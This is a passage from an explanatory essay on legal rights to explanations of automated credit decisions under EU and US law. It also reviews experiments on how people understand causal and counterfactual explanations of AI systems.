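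The word "solely" limits these rights. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. Article 22 does not apply unless the employee merely rubber-stamps the recommendation. However, in a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

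In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled a long disagreement among lawyers by ruling that the GDPR gives people a right to have an individual decision explained. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", but the score it disclosed showed very good credit standing.

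The Austrian court handling her case had appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding twelve months. The Court of Justice instead held that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not satisfy this duty. The company also had to explain why the actual result differed from the one it had disclosed.

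The judges added that a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Such a statement is a counterfactual about the software's inputs, and it can be correct but misleading as advice. In the invented savings example, the bank could truthfully say that an income of 80 would have been enough with everything else unchanged, although 70 would be enough once the applicant's savings had grown.

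A company that regards the information as a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't automatically exclude such information from disclosure. An authority could therefore examine the details behind a simple explanation, even when the applicant receives only the explanation.

The judgment does not require a bank to provide a causal decomposition or to find out why Anna earns less than she might have. The average effects of -16 and -18 points would not satisfy the duty, because they don't show which of her data the bank used or what difference those data made. An estimate from public records, like the one for New York mortgages, would be even further from describing the procedure "actually applied". The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the duty as telling people which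 data the company used and how. A direct effect for a single file can help to show this.

### The AI Act and its uncertain starting date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that people make with AI support. It gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must provide these explanations. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the act's Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

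The "role of the AI system" is the closest any of these provisions comes to mediation. When an employee decides after seeing a score, one could measure this role by comparing the decision with the one they would have made without the score. But the text does not require measurement, and a plain description of who did what may be enough.

A deployer may also lack the information to give a fuller explanation. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes a human resources department that uses software another company built on a third company's language model. The department depends on what those two companies disclose to answer a rejected applicant.

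Mahale writes that Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, while the duties to keep logs and technical documentation, which could support an explanation, have been postponed to 2 December 2027. The text of the amending regulation supports both points. For Annex III systems, it delays Sections 1 to 3 of the act's Chapter III, which contain those duties. It neither amends nor postpones Article 86, which lies outside that chapter.

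The right may not yet help anyone, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and the postponed sections also contain the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore concludes that the right will in practice apply only from the later date.

The transitional rule in the amended act strengthens this reading. Operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new starting date come under the act only if the systems' designs change significantly after that date, but operators of systems serving public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Read literally, the rule exempts a private bank that keeps its present scoring system unchanged. Until a court rules on this, an applicant refused in autumn 2026 can't rely on Article 86.

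For consumer credit, Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive may apply instead of Article 86. Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the right elsewhere, and Górski argues that Article 18(8) does provide it. Article 18(8) lets consumers obtain a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision. The directive, as adopted in 2023, requires member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) comes closer than Article 86 to requiring an explanation of what difference the processing made, but it too concerns the assessment and not the causes of a consumer's finances.

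### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The American Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, lenders must give the principal reasons and can't simply state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation's long-standing official commentary requires the reasons to be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, but it doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

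Under the commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system may choose as its reasons the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. Both methods measure an input's direct contribution against a reference group, and the two groups can produce different lists of reasons for the same refusal.

"Insufficient income" would be an adequate reason for Anna. Ben's notice might cite a short credit history. This could be true, because a better file would have got him the loan despite the deduction. But he would also have got the loan with the same file if he had been in group 0, so a notice that omitted his group would hide the direct effect. The law forbids the deduction, but the notice is a poor way to discover it.

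A more useful letter could tell Anna that the bank refused her because of her income, that the software would have approved her with a high income and the rest of her file unchanged, and that changing the group entry would have made no difference. These statements would meet much of the European duty and would give the reason American law requires. The bank could produce them by rerunning her file, without a causal graph of the world. They would leave out the indirect effect of her group on her income, which none of these laws requires the bank to explain.

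## What people understand from causal explanations

Anna could draw the wrong conclusion from the bank's letter even if every sentence in it were true. Experimenters can find out how often this happens by showing people an explanation and asking them questions with known answers. Many proposals are never tested this way. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21% of which included any test with users.

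### What people expect of an explanation

People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) cites the computer scientist Tim Miller on this point and describes an experiment that shows how it affects people's causal judgments. A runner with a sprained ankle takes a painkiller that causes fatigue, and loses a race. People judge that the painkiller caused her to lose if they know of another one without this side effect. If the other painkiller would also have tired her, they put less blame on the one she took.

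Anna would presumably contrast her refusal with an approval. The bank's decomposition instead contrasts two groups, and its direct effect relies on a cross-world comparison. An applicant unfamiliar with such comparisons has to learn how they work before she can understand a direct effect of 16 points.

Tešić and Hahn cite work by the psychologists Tania Lombrozo and David Lagnado, among others, as evidence that simpler explanations, with fewer causes, influence people's beliefs more. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, cite Lombrozo for the related point that people's own causal models are sparse and tend to include strong, salient factors.

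People look for causes that depart from what they consider normal. This idea underlies norm theory, which Heskes and colleagues used to defend causal Shapley values. But readers differ in what they consider normal. Someone who takes it for granted that group 1 earns less may not see the income gap as a cause of refusals, while someone else may think it is the only cause worth mentioning.

### Predicting what a system will do

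A common test of understanding is whether people can predict a system's next decision. Warren and colleagues asked 127 people to judge whether drinkers were over the legal limit for driving, according to a simulated app called SafeLimit. The app used five features: units of alcohol, weight, length of the drinking period, gender, and whether the person had eaten. In a training phase of 40 cases, participants made a prediction and then saw the right answer with one of three texts. The counterfactual group read, for example, that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. The causal group read that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and the control group only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without any feedback. These are the averages, with accuracy taken over both phases:

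| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The only statistically significant difference in accuracy was between the counterfactual group and the control group, which saw only the result. The counterfactual group was also more satisfied and trusting than the causal group, which saw explanations such as "because he drank 4 units". Neither group differed significantly from the control group in satisfaction or trust.

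With about 42 people per group, the experiment was too small to establish whether counterfactual and causal explanations work equally well for prediction. If the true difference were the 2.2 points observed, an experiment would need about 230 people per group to have a good chance of detecting it. The counterfactual sentences also contained more information, since they gave a value at which the answer would change. The causal sentences named one factor and did not describe how the factors work together, so the result provides little evidence about explanations based on a full causal model.

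Participants did better on the two features with only two values, gender and whether the person had eaten, than on weight or drinking time. Between training and testing, they improved only on those two features. A bank might therefore find it easier to explain the effect of a group entry than the effect of an income in thousands.

In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) tested a situation closer to Anna's. He asked 400 adults in France to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of 1,500 euros, and divided them into four groups of 100. The first group got no explanation. The second saw a points system that showed exactly how a simple model reached its decision. The third got Shapley values for a neural network's decision, and the fourth got the loan amount and duration at which a neural network's decision would change.

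Participants first rated on a scale of 1 to 7 how well they understood the algorithm, whether they knew how to change their application, and whether they could predict other decisions. They then answered two test questions on each point. In the table, each cell gives the average rating followed by the average number of correct answers out of two:

| Explanation | Understanding | Changing the application | Predicting other decisions |
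|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.06 / 1.06 | 3.97 / 0.49 | 3.93 / 0.78 |
| Points system | 4.90 / 1.36 | 4.84 / 1.36 | 5.02 / 1.22 |
| Shapley values | 4.45 / 1.52 | 4.46 / 0.55 | 4.31 / 0.80 |
| Counterfactual | 3.98 / 1.16 | 4.86 / 1.05 | 4.36 / 0.56 |

People who saw Shapley values were the best at identifying which features had counted for or against them. They also felt better able to change their application, but when tested on this, they did barely better than people who had seen no explanation. A Shapley value shows how much a feature contributed to a decision, not how the decision would change if the feature had a different value, and participants apparently did not notice this difference.

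The counterfactual group knew more about changing the application. The explanation had given them the thresholds for amount and duration, the features in the test questions, yet they averaged only about one correct answer out of two. One correct answer was to ask for 3,500 euros instead of 1,500, which may have seemed absurd. On other changes to the application, this group did worse than people who received no explanation. John-Mathews suggests that the explanation drew attention away from everything it left out, and warns that companies could use such explanations to withhold information.

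These results were preliminary and came from a single loan application, with two questions per skill, but they match a pattern in other work. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study of a simulated insulin app in which explanations that contrasted two outcomes made people feel they understood the system better but did not improve their predictions. Participants also tended to follow the app's advice even when it was wrong.

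### Causal chains in a strategy game

Two experiments tested explanations drawn from an explicit causal model. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which 120 people watched an AI agent play StarCraft II, a game in which players build bases and armies. Participants in the explanation groups could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action. The reply might be that it built supply depots rather than barracks to increase its number of depots, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

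Everyone then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so a participant who never ventured a prediction would score 8 out of 16. The averages for the four groups of 30 were:

| Explanation | Score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables only | 8.97 |
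| None | 8.53 |

The simpler causal explanations did significantly better than the last two conditions. The more detailed version did not differ significantly from any other group. None of the explanations significantly affected trust in the agent.

This is the best evidence that a causal model can help people predict what a system will do. However, Madumal and colleagues left most mediators out of the explanations, reporting only the first and last links of each causal chain, because a complete chain might overwhelm the reader. The experiment therefore does not show that people can follow an account of the full causal paths.

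A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), restored one kind of intermediate step to the explanations. In a preliminary study, 30 people wrote 240 explanations of the agent's behaviour, and most of these mentioned a later action that the current one would make possible. The researchers therefore wrote explanations of the form "A enables B and B causes C". For example, the agent trains marines to enable an attack, which will destroy enemy buildings.

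Ninety people each saw three game scenarios, one with the new explanations, one with the older causal ones and one with none. In the scenario closest to the normal game, people predicted 60% of actions correctly with the new explanations, 53% with the older ones and 38% with none. Both kinds of explanation helped, but each percentage is based on only 120 predictions, so the 7-point difference between them could easily be due to chance. Besides naming the enabled action, the new explanations stated a threshold, such as an optimal number of 18 units, so even a reliable advantage might not have come from naming the action.

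An explanation that names an intermediate step is also easier to follow than one that divides an effect into shares. A reader can understand that marines make an attack possible without knowing what share of their effect on the outcome came through the attack.

### Mistaking the model for the world

A person can predict a program's output well and still misunderstand what its explanation implies about the world. Tešić and Hahn tested this with a story about Tom, who wants a higher salary. An AI system has predicted that he earns less than £30,000. Participants rated nine factors, from having an advanced degree to owning an office plant, on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated how well each factor predicts salary and whether they would recommend that Tom act on it to raise his pay.

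In the first experiment, 93 people were split among three groups. One group was told nothing about an AI system, another learned its prediction, and the third also read counterfactual explanations, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary for Tom if he had owned an office plant. The explanations made people more willing to recommend actions such as getting an office plant. Compared with learning the prediction alone, they did not change how well people thought the factors predict salary. So people had inferred that changing a factor the system uses would raise a person's salary, although an office plant may at most be a sign of a good salary.

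The effect was fairly small, and it did not appear for education or the choice between public and private employment, which people already believed to affect pay. The ratings were also hypothetical, so we don't know whether anyone would have bought a plant.

In the second experiment, half of the 271 participants received a warning that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations described these correlations, not what causes higher salaries. The warning lowered recommendations to the level of people who had seen only the prediction. In this experiment, however, those people gave higher ratings than people who had heard nothing about an AI system, so the prediction itself may still have influenced what people believed about causes.

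A mediation analysis needs a more complicated warning than "correlation is not causation," because it combines claims about the software, which the bank can test, with claims about the world, which depend on a causal graph. If a report made both kinds of claim in the same sentence, that general warning would not tell readers which one to doubt.

Readers' existing beliefs also matter. Wan and colleagues ran a field experiment at a public employment agency in Europe from October 2019 to June 2020. Counsellors saw an algorithm's estimate of each client's risk of long-term unemployment and could accept or change it. Counsellors in three job centres also saw the six features with the largest SHAP scores, while those in three others did not. The counsellors then rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5.

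The researchers used the counsellors' own assessments to infer seven features that the counsellors seemed to treat as strong causes, such as age and receipt of a social subsidy. Showing SHAP's list raised confidence by 0.28 points more when the list contained at least four of these features than when it contained none. The difference was only 0.03 points when the comparison was with lists that contained up to two.

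So counsellors seem to have gained confidence when an explanation agreed with them, whether or not the assessment was better. The evidence is weaker than the published significance tests suggest, because the researchers assigned six job centres at random but tested the results as if they had assigned individual cases. If the finding holds for decompositions, a reader who already suspects the bank of discrimination would find "57% direct" more convincing than "36% direct", although both figures are correct for the loans.

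### Diagrams and written reports

Some researchers draw effects because a table of them is hard to read. Limited evidence suggests that this suits causal explanations. According to *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), participants in a 2020 pilot study by Taschdjian preferred causal explanations to other kinds when they saw them as charts, but liked them least as text. The pilot measured preference, and in the loan experiment people's preferences were a poor guide to what they had learned.

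*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) uses a Sankey diagram, in which the width of each stream shows the size of a quantity. In its example, from the Adult data (American census records of income), women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income. The diagram splits this gap into streams, the widest being a direct effect of about 16 points. For the loans, streams of 16 and 12 would join into one of 28.

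Berarducci and colleagues acknowledge that such a diagram works only if all the effects have the same sign. In the Washington mortgage data, the direct effect was larger than the whole gap. The diagram can't show this, because a combined stream can't be narrower than one of the streams that form it. A chart with steps up and down from one group's rate to the other's could show opposing effects, but its designer would have to choose the order of the steps.

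For readers who need more help, Berarducci and colleagues built a tool called FairMind. The user names the outcome, the protected feature, the mediators and the confounders. FairMind then calculates the effects and passes them to a language model, which writes a report. The researchers instruct the model not to invent numbers. It must say in plain words which group fares worse, interpret each effect in terms of possible discrimination, and state whether the gap is mainly direct, indirect or spurious.

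The published evaluation consists of one worked comparison, using data on 395 school students, with gender as the protected feature, passing an exam as the outcome and study time as the mediator. A language model wrote one report from FairMind's calculations and another from the raw data, which it had to analyze itself. Without FairMind, the model got the total effect wrong, drew an incorrect conclusion about study time and used 15,150 tokens, compared with 5,673 with FairMind.

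This is a good reason to do the arithmetic before the language model writes the report. It does not show how often reports based on correct figures contain mistakes, which would require checking many of them. Berarducci and colleagues also did not test whether anyone understood a report, although they describe the results as easy for non-specialists to interpret.

A report can also mislead even when its figures are accurate. The direct effect of 16 points came from an analysis with education as a confounder and working hours as a mediator. In another analysis of the same data, Berarducci and colleagues used relationship (a person's place in the household) and native country as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators. This time, 97% of the 17.4-point gap was spurious and the direct effect was -0.5 points, which they comment shows no substantial discrimination. Someone who received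 only one of the two reports would have no reason to suspect that another analysis of the same data gave such a different result.

Neither analysis has a convincing causal graph. Education does not determine gender, so if gender influences education, education should be a mediator. Relationship is also a problem because its values in the original Adult data include "husband" and "wife". If the version used here keeps them, it has almost no women listed as husbands to compare with the men. FairMind adds an imaginary case for every possible value, so where there are no real cases, it sets the chance of low income at 50%. This may partly explain the small total effect. The imaginary cases probably also explain why the overall gap differs between the two analyses, when it should depend only on gender and income.

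The instructions do not require the language model to mention the assumed graph, the margin of error or the results with other variables. Because the model may use only the figures supplied, it can't add what the calculation left out. Requiring it to name the main component would also hide that the answer depends on the order used. For the loans, a report based on FairMind's formula would describe the gap as mainly direct, though the other order makes it mainly indirect.

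The sign of an effect is another likely source of error. FairMind lists the indirect effect of the reverse change, which has to be subtracted when calculating the gap. In the second Adult analysis, this effect was -1.0 points, so subtracting it added 1.0 point to the gap. The language model's instructions state that the indirect effect starts from the other group, but a reader who sees the minus sign could easily conclude that hours and occupation reduced the gap.

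### An experiment that would test a split

None of these studies tested what people understand when they are shown an effect divided into direct and indirect parts. A brief search of preprints found no experiment that did, though one may exist. Recent work has mostly continued to study feature scores. *CoAX* (2026), for example, had 335 people predict an AI's decisions with no explanation or with one of two kinds of feature score. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the evidence that explanations help users as mixed, and notes that few studies have tested whether more correct explanations improve human understanding.

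The loan example would be suitable for such an experiment because every answer is known. All participants would read about the bank, its 28-point gap and the refusals of Anna and Ben. They would then see one of five things:

| Explanation | Content |
|---|---|
| Gap only | Nothing more |
| One split | 16 points direct, 12 through income |
| Both splits | The same, plus 10 points direct and 18 through income |
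| Approval rates | 68%, 50%, 52% and 40%, with what each one describes |
| Reruns | What happened when the bank changed only the group entry in Anna's and Ben's files |

Half of each group would get the explanation as text and half as a chart. The experimenter would then ask how much of the gap would close if the bank stopped the deduction tomorrow. The correct answer is 10 points, but people who had seen only one split would probably say 16. Another question would be whether Anna would have got the loan if her group entry alone had been different. People who had seen the reruns could answer no, but those who had seen only averages should reply that they can't tell from the figures. A further question would be whether the explanation proves that group membership lowered anyone's income, and the correct answer is no for all five explanations.

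Participants should rate their own understanding before the test, as in John-Mathews's study, so that the experimenter can compare their ratings with their results. Some should receive a split based on an obviously wrong graph, to see whether they object, and some should receive a warning that separates the tested claims about the software from the assumed claims about the world. Applicants, auditors and engineers need explanations for different purposes, so each group would need different questions. A version for AI agents could divide an effect between later choices and the environment and ask people to find the cause of a failure, as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) did with 70 participants.

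The five groups would need about 1,150 people in total to detect differences as small as the one between the counterfactual and causal groups in the drinking study, and comparing text with charts within each group would take more. The experimenter should also report the results of people who fail a comprehension check. *CoAX* excluded 165 of 500 recruits for failing a simple check after a tutorial on its explanations. This matters because a bank has to send a letter, without a tutorial, to every applicant it refuses, including those who would fail such a check.
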